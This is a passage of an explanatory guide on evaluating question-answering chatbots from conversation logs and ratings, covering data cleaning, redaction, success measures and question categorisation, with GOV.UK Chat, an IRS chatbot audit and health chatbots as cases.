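# Evaluating a live question-answering chatbot from its conversation logs and user feedback

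## What a question-answering chatbot records about its users

A question-answering chatbot is a program that takes a question typed in everyday language and replies with information, usually on behalf of an organisation such as a council, a library or a government department. It may serve the public or the organisation's own staff. Most chatbots save each question and reply in a database called a log, and many let users rate a reply, typically by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Organisations use these records to judge how well the chatbot works and to decide what to repair. The records cost little to collect because the software produces them anyway, and they come from real users with real problems. But they are easy to misread because they don't show whether the answers were true, which is what an organisation most wants to know.

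On 14 May 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, officially launched GOV.UK Chat, an assistant in its mobile app that answers questions from the site's published guidance. The assistant had been available in the app, without publicity, since 26 March. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reported that in those seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Those people were a small part of the possible audience, since the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, who have to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). By July the app had passed 600,000 downloads, though *GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) put the chatbot's users only at "thousands". In August, in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK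 app* (GDS, 2026), the team still called the tool experimental and planned to keep improving it from real-world interactions, work that consists largely of reading logs.

### How the two kinds of chatbot handle a question

An intent-based chatbot matches each question to one of a fixed set of topics, which developers call intents, and returns the reply for that topic. Before launch, staff choose the topics, write a reply for each, and list ways people might phrase the question. When a message comes in, the software compares it with those phrasings and picks the topic that fits best. If nothing fits, it sends a stock message saying it did not understand. Ada, a company that sells chatbots, describes a third outcome in its product documentation, *Understand the needs, clarification, and not understood answers*. When a message is vague ("Help!") or contains two questions, the software shows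 buttons for the most likely topics and lets the user choose.

Such a chatbot logs the matched topic beside each question, which makes some kinds of analysis very easy. McNeal and Newyear, in *The Learning Curve*, a 2013 guide for libraries, describe a tool that ranks the patterns in a chatbot's script by how often users' questions triggered them. One pattern is a catch-all that applies when no other does, so a librarian can select it to see every question for which nobody had written a reply. McNeal and Newyear expected the catch-all to be among the most frequent patterns, and warned that many of its entries would be gibberish or typing errors, with legitimate questions mixed in.

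A match recorded in the log can still be wrong, however. GDS quotes this question from a GOV.UK Chat user: "I had a provisional license but lost it. How can I renew it". The person needs a replacement but asks to "renew" the licence. An intent-based chatbot with separate topics for renewals and lost licences could easily send the renewal instructions. The log would then contain a recognised topic and a complete reply, with nothing to indicate the mistake.

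A retrieval-augmented chatbot has no prewritten replies to choose from. It searches a set of documents and has a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) write an answer from the passages found. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and DSIT, the government department to which GDS belongs, published a detailed account of it in October 2025, when it was still on trial. Ahead of time, the software cuts about 100,000 pages of guidance into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A question then goes through these steps:

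1. The software scans the question for telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and informs the user. Otherwise it saves the question.
2. A language model sorts the question by type. The types include greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions about guidance, as GDS explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and the type determines what sort of reply follows.
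3. For a genuine question, the software converts the wording into numbers as well and looks for the passages closest in meaning.
4. The language model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer.
5. A language model checks the draft for tone, for quality and for advice that the chatbot should not give. Only a draft that passes reaches the user, with links to the pages behind it.

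A question can fail at almost any of these points. Each failure produces a declined question, meaning one the chatbot did not answer, whether the user saw a "did not understand" message, a refusal or a referral elsewhere. The remedy depends on where the question failed. A search that finds nothing requires better documents or a better search, while an overcautious check at the last step requires a change to the check. An analyst can tell these cases apart only if the software saves the result of every step as well as the final reply. Some failures may leave no record. In the design that DSIT describes, the software saves a question only after the scan for personal data, so a count of declined questions from that database would be too low.

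### The fields of a log

A usable log has one row for each question. Field names vary between products, but the contents are much the same.

| Field | Contents | Use in analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | The user's words as typed | Finding out what people want to know |
| Time | Date and hour of the question | Spotting surges, and comparing the periods before and after a change |
| Conversation number | A code shared by all questions in one exchange | Reading a question in context |
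| Matched topic (intent-based) | The topic that the software chose | Counting topics and finding mismatches |
| Retrieved passages (retrieval-augmented) | The extracts that the language model received | Tracing a bad answer to the search, the documents or the writing |
| Reply | What the user saw | Separating answers from declined questions, and grading answers |
| Software version | The model, settings and documents in use | Keeping results from different systems apart |
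| Rating | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, score or survey reply, if any | Learning what some users thought |

The conversation number matters because it links questions that may not make sense alone. *Application*, the guide to GOV.UK Chat's software, defines a question as an individual query and a conversation as all the questions and answers in one user's interaction. The chatbot uses earlier messages as context for later ones, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), so someone who has asked about childcare support can follow up with "and for twins?" and get a sensible reply. Someone reading only that row of the log couldn't tell what the user meant. *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's privacy notice for the 2025 trial, says that GDS links a person's messages through a code tied to their sign-in, so a conversation can also stretch over several days.

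A percentage of questions can differ from a percentage of users because it gives more weight to people who ask a lot. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web trial, a little over two each on average, while 641 people asked 2,670 in a later four-week app trial, or about four each.

The software version is the field people most easily forget to record. Trendall recounts that GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's model Claude. For evaluation purposes, answers from before and after such a switch come from two different chatbots, even though users saw the same name. DSIT's account gives the model's dated release, and a log needs the same level of detail.

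Many designs store users' ratings in the same database as the questions and answers. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) describes a plan for GOV.UK Chat to store questions, answers and feedback together, and to export a separate copy for analysis and as a record of the system's behaviour in case of a dispute over liability. In practice, the rating field is empty on most rows because few users rate answers.

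### Answer rate, accuracy, satisfaction and resolution

People who run chatbots often ask for "the success rate", and at least four quantities go by that name.

Answer rate is the share of questions that received an answer, right or wrong. An analyst can compute it over all questions or only over in-scope questions, which are those the chatbot is meant to answer, whether or not its documents contain the answer. The in-scope rate is usually higher because a well-built chatbot declines to answer most out-of-scope questions. A reported answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers.

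Accuracy is the share of answers that a qualified grader judges correct using written criteria. It excludes declined questions. Raising the answer rate can lower accuracy. If a developer sets an intent-based chatbot to accept weaker matches, the chatbot will answer more questions, but many of the additional answers will be wrong.

Satisfaction is how content the user is with the answer, and other people can only infer it from what the user says or does. Correctness is one of several things that affect it. When GDS simulated faster replies in a test, satisfaction went up.

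Resolution is whether the user's problem was solved. This may become clear only later, or somewhere the chatbot's software does not record. The British government hopes that GOV.UK Chat will relieve call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day, according to *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, the official launch announcement. If someone reads the chatbot's answer and rings anyway, the call centre still has to handle the call, but the telephone system records it and the chat log shows only the question and answer. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, found a related problem in the logs of a retrieval-augmented system connected to GOV.UK's content. By answering straight away, the system could misread what a person needed and lead them to a dead end.

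Answer rate, satisfaction, accuracy and problem resolution can differ widely for the same conversation. In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks a city housing office's chatbot how long she has to appeal a rejected transfer request. The chatbot replies within seconds, in clear and friendly language, that she has 28 days, but the real limit is 21. She clicks the thumbs-up and sends her appeal on the twenty-fifth day, and the office rejects it as late. The exchange raises the chatbot's answer rate and satisfaction score, and lowers its measured accuracy only if someone grades the answer. The tenant's problem remains unsolved, but the chat log doesn't show this.

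GDS publishes separate figures for GOV.UK Chat's in-scope answer rate (88%), accuracy (90%) and user satisfaction (64%, from a survey of app users), but gives no percentage for resolution. In the same survey, 73% thought the chatbot was useful, so even two questions about users' opinions can give results nine points apart.

### Four outcomes, of which the log distinguishes two

Each question ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the chatbot answered and whether it was right to do what it did.

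| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | Answered correctly: the user received a correct answer | Answered wrongly: the user received a false or misleading answer |
| **Declined** | Declined rightly: the question was out of scope, or the chatbot had no sound basis for an answer | Declined wrongly: the question was in scope and the chatbot had the material to answer it |

GOV.UK Chat provides likely examples of wrong answers, questions rightly declined and questions wrongly declined. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), citing a report in The Times, says that in the weeks around the launch the tax expert Dan Neidle described some of the chatbot's replies on tax as misleading, including on the eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare. If he is right, those were wrong answers. During the two trials, users made 508 attempts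 to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply. Its safeguards stopped all of them, so these count as questions rightly declined. GDS also noticed that some people on the website got no answer only because of how they phrased their question. If the guidance covered their question, the chatbot was wrong to decline it. GDS has since made the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions.

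The distinction between right and wrong refusals matters because a chatbot should decline some questions. GDS holds that a partial reply or none is better than a misleading one when there is little guidance on a topic or the question is out of scope. A chatbot that answered everything would have a perfect answer rate but would leave some users worse off than if it had not replied.

An analyst can use the log alone to tell which row of this table a question belongs in, but not which column. The reply field is enough to separate answers from refusals, though the team needs a stated rule for counting partial answers and requests for clarification as one or the other. The log doesn't show whether an answer is right, because the software saves false answers in the same form as true ones. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages helps somewhat, but a faithful summary of an outdated page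 is still wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to look at each question to place it in the correct column.

In an invented example, a housing assistant received 10,000 questions in one month. It answered 8,500 and declined 1,500, an answer rate of 85%. These totals don't show whether 8,000 of the answers were correct or only 4,000, or whether the assistant was right to decline most of the questions it declined. Users rated 306 of the answers, 136 with a thumbs-up and 170 with a thumbs-down, so 44% of the ratings were positive.

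The assistant answered 85% of questions, and 44% of its ratings were positive. The housing office's manager can't safely conclude from the answer rate that the assistant copes with nearly everything people ask, because an unknown number of its 8,500 answers were wrong. Nor can the manager safely conclude from the ratings that it lets down more than half of the people who use it, since 8,194 of those answers have no rating.

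## Checking and preparing the log before analysing it

The housing office's answer rate of 85% depends on its log holding exactly 10,000 questions, all from users and each counted once. A raw export from a chatbot's database usually also includes messages that staff sent while testing, requests from other software, and button clicks stored as typed text. An analyst has to sort these out before calculating any percentage.

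Suppose that the invented housing assistant's export for the month had 12,500 rows. The analyst might get down to 10,000 like this:

| Step | Rows removed | Rows left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw export | – | 12,500 |
| Staff tests | 400 | 12,100 |
| Automated traffic | 350 | 11,750 |
| Accidental repeats | 250 | 11,500 |
| Button clicks, moved to a separate file | 1,500 | 10,000 |

It helps to keep a record of each preparation step and an untouched copy of the export, so that a colleague can check or reverse any step.

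### Choosing what to count

Each row of the log can represent a message, a question, a conversation or a user. Messages include everything the user sends, even "hello" and "thanks", so counting them overstates the demand for information. Questions are the natural unit for deciding which content to write, and conversations are the natural unit for studying whether people leave too early. Only a count of users shows how many people the chatbot reaches.

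The log may not support every unit of analysis. In *Quantitative User Data From a Chatbot Developed for Women With Gestational Diabetes*, Sagstad, Morken and colleagues (2022) analysed 20 weeks of records from Dina, a Norwegian chatbot about diabetes in pregnancy. The records contained 2,838 questions in 610 conversations. Because Dina required no login and the data were anonymous, they could not tell whether 610 people had used it or far fewer, or whether those people had diabetes. They therefore used the conversation as their unit of analysis and referred to "users of the chatbot" rather than women with the condition.

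Conversations with Dina contained between one and 38 questions, and more than half had three or fewer, so a few persistent people could dominate a count of questions. If the log identifies users, an analyst can repeat the main calculations with only one conversation per user to see whether the results hold. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over several messages, includes this and other checks, and its main estimates stayed stable across most of them.

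### Removing tests, automated traffic and duplicates

Sagstad and colleagues excluded the test conversations that Dina's managers had added to train the chatbot, because these did not come from its intended users. Testers tend to ask deliberately hard or silly questions repeatedly, which can make a chatbot look worse than it is. Removing tests is easy if staff always test from marked accounts. Otherwise the analyst has to guess from the time, the network address or the wording. Guessing is harder when the chatbot serves staff, because the same person may both test it and ask it real questions.

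Automated traffic includes monitoring programs, which may send the same question every few minutes to check that the chatbot is running. AI agents are a newer source. Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026), in *chATLAS*, describe an assistant that searches documents for members of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. They also let other AI systems query the same documents, and they expect that an agent may search several times to answer one complex question. Some of these requests may be made on a person's behalf, so they should not all be deleted, but they should not be counted as people's questions either. If the log records the channel (website, messaging app or other software), analysts can count them separately.

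Whether to remove a duplicate depends on why the text appears twice. If a user sends the same words twice within a few seconds, the cause is probably a double click or a faulty connection, and one row can be removed. If two people ask the same question, both rows should stay because they are evidence of demand. Exact duplicates may have little effect on the results. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, removing them took out seven conversations and left the rounded results unchanged.

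Merging questions that are only similar is riskier. The chATLAS log has two slightly differently worded questions about whether the software measures certain positions from the centre of the detector or from the point of collision. The developers judged both answers careful, but one received a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. An analyst who merged the rows would have to discard one of the votes, and would lose the evidence that a single click is an unreliable measure of quality.

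### Separating typed questions from button clicks

Users of Dina could type a question or click a button labelled with a theme, and the log displayed both the same way. If "blood sugar" appeared in the log, Sagstad and colleagues could not tell whether a user had typed those words or clicked the button.

Dina failed to answer 326 of the 2,838 questions, or 11.5%. Every button led to a prepared reply, so only typed questions could fail. Unless nobody used the buttons, the failure rate for typed questions was therefore higher than 11.5%. The log gives no way to estimate how many questions were typed, but the rate would be 23% if half were typed and 46% if a quarter were.

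The total also included 344 entries that were greetings, theme-button clicks or requests for information about the chatbot. Excluding them raises the failure rate to 13%.

Buttons also affect how often each subject appears in a log, because people click on what they are shown. Blood glucose was Dina's most frequent subject, at 24% of questions, and Sagstad and colleagues acknowledge that the suggested themes may have influenced what users looked up. For the invented housing assistant, putting the 1,500 clicks back in would raise the answer rate from 85% to 87%, even though the number of typed questions answered would stay the same.

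### Marking changes to the software and the interface

Between the two periods that Sagstad and colleagues studied, Dina moved to Norway's national health platform and got a new interface. The share of questions that were attempts to navigate fell from 18% to 7%, and the share of conversations with four to six questions fell from 26% to 18%. The researchers took this as a sign that the new version needed fewer steps, but conceded that a short conversation might also mean the user had given up. The audience may also have changed with the platform. An analyst who didn't know the date of the move could easily have attributed the whole difference to a change in users' needs.

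Usage logs can reflect a chatbot's default settings as well as its users' preferences. chATLAS has a search mode, which lists relevant documents, and an assistant mode, which writes an answer from them. About a third of the logged queries used search mode, but it was the default for much of the period, and its share fell sharply once the developers made assistant mode the default. Egan and colleagues conclude that the split reflects the default as much as what users wanted. Growth in use can also reflect easier access. Use of chATLAS rose noticeably in mid-2025, when the team made it available inside the messaging platform that CERN staff already used.

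What counts as an answer can also change between versions. chATLAS now uses a language model to sort each question before the search. If someone asks who holds a post, the software refers them to the official list of appointments. A referral counts as a declined question, so the answer rate could fall even though users ask the same questions and the new behaviour is safer. The developers can trace such effects because they save each sorting decision along with the model and the version of its instructions.

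Analysts sometimes create a similar distortion by keeping only the rows with a rating. Users of chATLAS rarely vote on its answers, and when Egan and colleagues chose examples of how people use it, they had to add unrated ones to cover kinds of use missing from the rated ones. These included a pasted error message, a question in French, and questions about booking shifts and who coordinates a team. Questions about the collaboration's procedures, such as booking shifts, are among the most common in the full log. The paper gives no counts, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is. A team can measure the gap in its own log by comparing the mix of subjects, languages and question lengths in the rated rows with the mix in all rows.

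### Checking that the totals agree

Simple arithmetic catches many remaining errors. Answered and declined questions should add up to the total, no answer should have two ratings unless the software allows it, and percentages should match the counts reported with them. For example, the article on Dina gives the share of questions answered as 88.51% in some places and 88.15% in another. Dividing the counts shows that 88.51% is correct.

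A US government audit found much larger discrepancies. In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined two services that the IRS runs mainly for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. One is live chat, in which human employees reply. The other is an intent-based chatbot, which the IRS introduced in December 2021 and from which users can move to live chat.

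The auditors looked at statistical reports on live chats handled by IRS employees from February 2023 to December 2024. In 193 hourly records, an employee was shown handling between 4 and 603 chats at once, although managers said the system allowed three. IRS technicians thought that employees might be leaving finished chats open, which the software kept counting until it closed them after four hours. In April 2025 the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time, but its reports for that autumn still showed 23 employees with as many as 11 chats at once. By December neither the IRS nor its supplier had found the root cause.

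The value of 603 was clearly wrong, but the same fault could also have recorded one chat as two, an error that would be hard to notice. To check, TIGTA read transcripts for 40 employees chosen from the records with more plausible values. Of these, 24 had worked on several chats at once. Twelve of the 24 did so while they had a chat open in which the taxpayer had verified their identity, which created a risk of disclosing one person's tax details to another. Because the auditors chose the sample by judgement, these proportions can't be generalised to all employees.

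The second discrepancy was in the outcome codes. Employees were supposed to close each chat with one of three codes (resolved, disconnected, or referred to the department's telephone line). The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew that the totals did not match but had not investigated. TIGTA found that employees had closed some chats with no code and others with several. There were therefore more errors than the surplus of 22,628, because each missing code cancels out an extra one. The totals could match even if thousands of records were wrong, so it is better to check that every chat has exactly one code.

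TIGTA's breakdown of the 635,684 total includes 136,838 abandoned chats, which ended before the taxpayer reached an employee who could have entered a code. Unless the 613,056 chats also include abandoned ones, the two totals cover different sets of chats.

The word "resolved" was no more reliable. A chat counted as resolved if the employee dealt with the inquiry or referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, but a referral to the department's own telephone line counted as unresolved. Neither code shows whether the taxpayer's problem was solved.

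The resolution rate also depended on whether the analysis included abandoned chats. TIGTA counted 290,181 chats as resolved, 46% of its total. The IRS normally excluded abandoned chats, which raises the rate to 58%. Excluding them also hid a rise in abandoned chats, from 33,781 in 2023 (with January missing) to 103,057 in 2024.

None of those figures describes the automated chatbot. Users who finished without moving to live chat saw a two-question survey on whether the information had helped. A closing message thanked them and added, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When TIGTA's auditors asked for the results, officials said that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies.

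The auditors tested the chatbot themselves in March 2025. They typed 53 terms into its search box, and it either didn't recognise or inadequately answered 44 of them (83%). "Debit Card", for instance, only brought back the opening menu, and some terms returned programming code. The auditors also clicked through 206 scripted paths from the first menu to the end and found that 29 (14%) needed improvement, some because of broken links and others because the reply offered a form without explaining how to fill it in.

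When a log mixes typing with clicking, a single failure rate can hide a difference as large as that between 83% and 14%. The auditors chose the terms, and nobody knows how often users typed them, so neither figure measures the failure rate taxpayers experienced. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could not type keywords. The IRS told TIGTA that it had since repaired the links and inadequate replies, and it accepted all nine of the audit's recommendations, including a control to ensure that each chat has one outcome code.

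These tests need no special access and take little time. A team that tries the most common questions each month, both by typing them and by clicking, will find some faults even when its statistics are unusable.

### Removing personal details and protecting the log

To protect the people in the log, the analyst also removes account codes and any personal details before sharing it more widely. This is the last preparation step because the analyst may need the codes to find duplicates and link questions into conversations. Graders and outside contractors rarely need them.

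The obligation to users begins before they type anything. Dina told its users that the service was anonymous, asked them not to enter personal information and said that researchers might use the data. People who want to use GOV.UK Chat must accept the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions*, which state that GDS will collect information about them. Its *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains how to ask for the deletion of statistics about their use. The Department for Business and Trade lets users in its AI assistant trial request a copy of their data or, in some circumstances, its erasure. An organisation can meet these requests only if it can find a given person's rows in the log. Dina's anonymous log protected users better, but its managers could not have found one user's questions to delete them.

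People may include personal details even when asked not to. The usual remedy is redaction, in which software finds names, addresses and similar details and replaces them with labels. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, checked 115,620 messages that an online tutoring platform had redacted with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. Using a language model and human reviewers, they found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 with names. Capital letters and punctuation affected what the tool caught. In examples they constructed, it caught "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia", which is how many people type to a chatbot.

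The tool also removed too much. Of the 4,648 messages it altered, 65% contained needless redactions, often because it had mistaken part of a calculation for a driving licence or telephone number. The researchers never saw the original text, so they had to infer from context what had been removed. Language models did better when their instructions explained that the conversations were about mathematics. The best of them had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.38 for Presidio. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a tool misses personal details and when it removes harmless text. A tool could make the same mistakes in a housing log full of rents, dates and flat numbers, and a question without its amounts and dates may be impossible to grade.

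Redaction tools also miss personal details in other kinds of text. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that on criminal case files, Presidio missed at least one name in 71% of cases and OpenAI's Privacy Filter did so in 67%. An organisation should therefore read a random sample of its own redacted rows before sharing the rest, and decide in advance what to do about leaks. GOV.UK's *PII process (Google Analytics data)* is a workable model, though it was written for website statistics. Anyone who spots a personal detail reports it quickly. The analytics team then finds out how long it has been there and why, informs a privacy specialist, and deletes it if appropriate.

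Even perfect redaction would leave clues to users' identities. A tenant might write to the invented housing assistant, "I'm the only wheelchair user in Block C, when will you fix the lift?" The message contains no name, but any neighbour could identify the sender. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of all donated messages. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked a language model to infer users' characteristics from the rest. It reached an F1 of 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, but only 0.51 for age group.

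Guessing someone's country reveals much less than naming them, and the model made serious mistakes, such as classifying half of the women as men. A ChatGPT history is also far longer and more varied than a few questions to a council, although a log that links one tenant's questions over several years begins to resemble one. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* argues that organisations should rely on restricting access and keeping less data, because redaction alone is superficial. GOV.UK Chat restricts access by role. According to DSIT, only members of the AI team can open the administration system, where they review answer quality and malicious use.

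Keeping less data usually means setting a date for deletion. Under Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Chatbot and Webchat*, the system automatically deletes web chats after two years. A shorter period reduces what a thief or a future owner could obtain. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in late 2026, after the AI companion service Character.AI went bankrupt, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of its users' data, including chats from more than 21 million US accounts. The company insisted in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the data would go only to a buyer continuing the service and would not include any accounts of under-18s.

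Deleting old conversations can make it impossible to compare performance over time. The IRS's supplier made live-chat reports available for only 18 months, so TIGTA had no figures for January 2023 and could not compare two full years. An organisation can avoid most of that loss by saving monthly totals for each subject, outcome and software version before the conversations are deleted.

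## Sorting users' questions into categories

Once a log holds only typed questions, an analyst can count what people ask about, but the counts depend on the categories used. The topics that an intent-based chatbot matches to questions cover only what staff thought of before launch, and a retrieval-augmented chatbot may record no topics at all. In both cases, the analyst needs to develop categories from the questions themselves.

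### Four labels for each question

Giving each question separate labels for subject, purpose, scope and risk avoids the overlaps that occur in a single list of categories. The subject is what the question is about, and the purpose is what the user wants: a fact, a procedure, advice on their own case, or a person to talk to. The scope is whether the chatbot is meant to answer the question, and the risk is the harm that a wrong answer could do. People new to this work often write a single list, such as "repairs, rent, transfers, urgent, not our job". A tenant's message about a gas leak belongs under both "repairs" and "urgent" in that list, so the counts depend on which one the labeller picks.

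Here are six questions to the invented housing assistant, labelled in all four ways:

| Question | Subject | Purpose | In scope? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you close on Friday? | Office hours | Fact | Yes | Low |
| How long do I have to appeal a refused transfer? | Transfers | Fact | Yes | High |
| Do you think I'd win my transfer appeal? | Transfers | Advice on own case | No | High |
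| How do I add my partner to my tenancy? | Tenancies | Procedure | Yes | Medium |
| I can smell gas, put me through to someone | Repairs | A person | Yes | High |
| How do I fill in my tax return? | Tax | Procedure | No | Medium |

No label can be reliably inferred from the others. The two questions about transfers have the same subject but differ in scope, because the office doesn't let the chatbot predict its decisions. The closing time and the appeal deadline are both simple facts, but a mistake about the deadline could make a tenant miss the chance to appeal.

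Separate labels also need fewer definitions. With eight subjects, four purposes, two values for scope and three for risk, the office must write 17 definitions. A single list that kept the same distinctions would need 8 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 192 categories, most of them nearly empty.

The most important label depends on the decision being made. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" made up nearly 80% of conversations. They call these categories topics, but the names describe purposes. A housing office that learned that most of its users were "seeking information" would still need to know what the questions were about to decide which page to rewrite.

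Risk is the hardest of the four to define. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) broke it into parts in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a study of 249,834 conversations with Claude. They had a language model assess whether the user's task could be undone, who else would see the result and how much damage a mistake could do, and then choose one of four levels. About 24% of conversations on legal and financial guidance were rated high stakes, compared with 12% across all subjects. An office that treated every legal question as high-risk would therefore spend most of its checking time on lower-stakes ones.

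The labels for each question should be stored in the same row of the log, because they are most useful in combination. *SHIP* (2026) points out that most earlier research on finding categories in private data handles each attribute separately and publishes separate totals. From those totals, a manager might learn that 20% of questions concern transfers and 15% are high-risk, but not how many are both. Subject labels also let an analyst weight ratings by topic or check whether the mix of questions has changed between two months.

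### Writing a codebook and testing it

A codebook contains the written definitions and examples that people or models use to assign questions to categories. To draft one, the analyst reads a random sample of perhaps 300 questions, along with any earlier messages needed to understand them, and notes which kinds of questions recur. The analyst then writes a one-sentence definition for each category and adds a few typical questions and at least one borderline case, with a decision on where it belongs. For example, a tenant's question "Can I pay late this month?" might go under rent, unless the tenant mentions a delayed benefit payment.

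A random sample can miss rare subjects. If one question in 200 is about fire safety, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a way to reduce this risk by using software to group similar conversations and then sampling from each group in turn. The resulting sample is good for drafting categories but not for estimating their size, because it deliberately contains a larger share of rare questions than the logs do.

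Two people should then label the same questions without consulting each other. Suppose that two housing officers each decide whether 100 questions to the invented assistant ask for advice on the user's own case:

| | Officer B: own case | Officer B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer A: own case** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Officer A: something else** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

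They agree on 80 questions out of 100, but some of that agreement is luck. Each officer chose "own case" 30% of the time, so even if they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen it for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions and both rejected it for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers improve on chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

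kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. If each officer marks four of 100 questions as high-risk and they have only one in common, they still agree on 94 of the 100, because both leave 93 unmarked. Kappa is only 0.22, which better reflects that they don't share an idea of what "high-risk" means.

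*TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) calls kappa values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate agreement and values above 0.6 substantial. These bands are conventions, and a team should also consider how much harm a wrong label would do. In that study, members of the research team labelled 400 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an AI search assistant, with three labellers per conversation. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several labellers, was 0.624 on the main subject but only 0.553 on what the user wanted, even though there were 25 subjects to choose from and only 10 purposes. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, since judging a purpose takes more inference than recognising a subject.

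The disagreements are more useful than the score because they can show where a definition is unclear. If the officers read the 20 questions they labelled differently, they might find several like "Can I keep a dog?", which could be about the general rule or about the tenant's own dog. They could then decide that a question asks for own-case advice only if the answer depends on facts about the user. After revising the definition, they need to label a new sample, because a definition written to settle those 20 questions will naturally work on them.

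Shao and colleagues tested their definitions on ten public conversations for each label. At first, the language model matched the researchers' labels 56% of the time. They revised the instructions until it matched every label on those same conversations, so the final result doesn't show how accurate the model would be on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, since a labeller who is right 74% of the time has about a one-in-20 chance of labelling ten in a row correctly.

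In a larger trial on 10,000 public conversations, the same researchers also found that the model tended to choose the middle value on some five-point scales, so they added a sixth point to remove the middle. A team that rates risk on a scale can do the same for human raters, who may also choose the middle value when unsure.

Every codebook also needs an "other" category, and someone has to read the questions put in it. If the invented housing office introduces a parking permit scheme, the first questions about permits won't fit any existing category. Without "other", they will be filed under "repairs" or "tenancies" and nobody will notice them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), which describes software for analysing the logs of AI agents, warns that old categories can impose an outdated view on new data.

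A small "other" category doesn't prove that the codebook is complete. In the Bing Copilot study, fewer than 0.5% of conversations fell outside the categories that language models had devised, but broad categories can absorb almost anything. It is worth reading a few questions from every category each month, as well as everything in "other". When the team adds a category, it should record the date and relabel earlier questions. Otherwise, users will seem to have started asking about the subject only when the category was added.

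### Aurora, a chatbot for parents

A published study of a chatbot called Aurora shows how much category counts depend on such choices. Aurora was an intent-based chatbot on Facebook Messenger that advised Portuguese parents on babies' sleep and feeding. Liebetrau, Densmore and Nunes (2025), in *Engagement of Parents with the Aurora Child Health Chatbot*, analysed 24,350 interactions by 718 active users, after excluding 325 people who had sent only a few messages. Sleep accounted for 80% of questions, feeding for 11% and other health matters for 9%. (The article's abstract gives 13% and 7% for the last two.)

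The 80% partly reflects what the chatbot offered, though parents of babies certainly worry about sleep. Aurora was built around the subject and sent paying subscribers daily tips on it, and users chose from menus in 87% of interactions. The smallest category contained some of the riskiest questions. For example, one mother asked whether she could take the antihistamine Aerius while breastfeeding, and Aurora replied that it could not understand her.

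Aurora returned an error message in 18% of all interactions but in 46% of replies to typed questions. Another 35% of those replies were incomplete, 8% referred the user to a health professional and 11% were accurate. Users who rated the chatbot nevertheless gave it an average of 4.37 stars out of 5.

Many of the incomplete replies occurred because parents asked about two things at once. A mother might describe a baby who woke hourly and fed constantly, and Aurora would respond only to the sleep problem. If a codebook allows only one subject per question, the analysis will miss the second subject too. The team can split such questions into parts, or record a main subject and a second one. If questions can have two subjects, the percentages can add up to more than 100, and the report should explain why.

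The study's percentages are uncertain. The log did not distinguish typed messages from menu choices, so the researchers counted messages of fewer than three words as menu choices. That rule would misclassify "reflux symptoms" if a parent typed it. The researchers also deliberately selected which messages to read, including those around error messages. If the 46% comes from that selection, it is probably too high.

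Finally, the first author classified the messages alone, and the article reports no measure of agreement. A second person should have checked the distinction between "incomplete" and "error". One parent wrote that her baby couldn't sleep for three hours, probably because of colic, and received a general introduction to Aurora's sleep programme. The study counts that reply as incomplete because it contained some relevant information, but another labeller could reasonably have called it an error.

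### Grouping questions automatically

Software can propose categories from the whole log in minutes. A common method has four steps:

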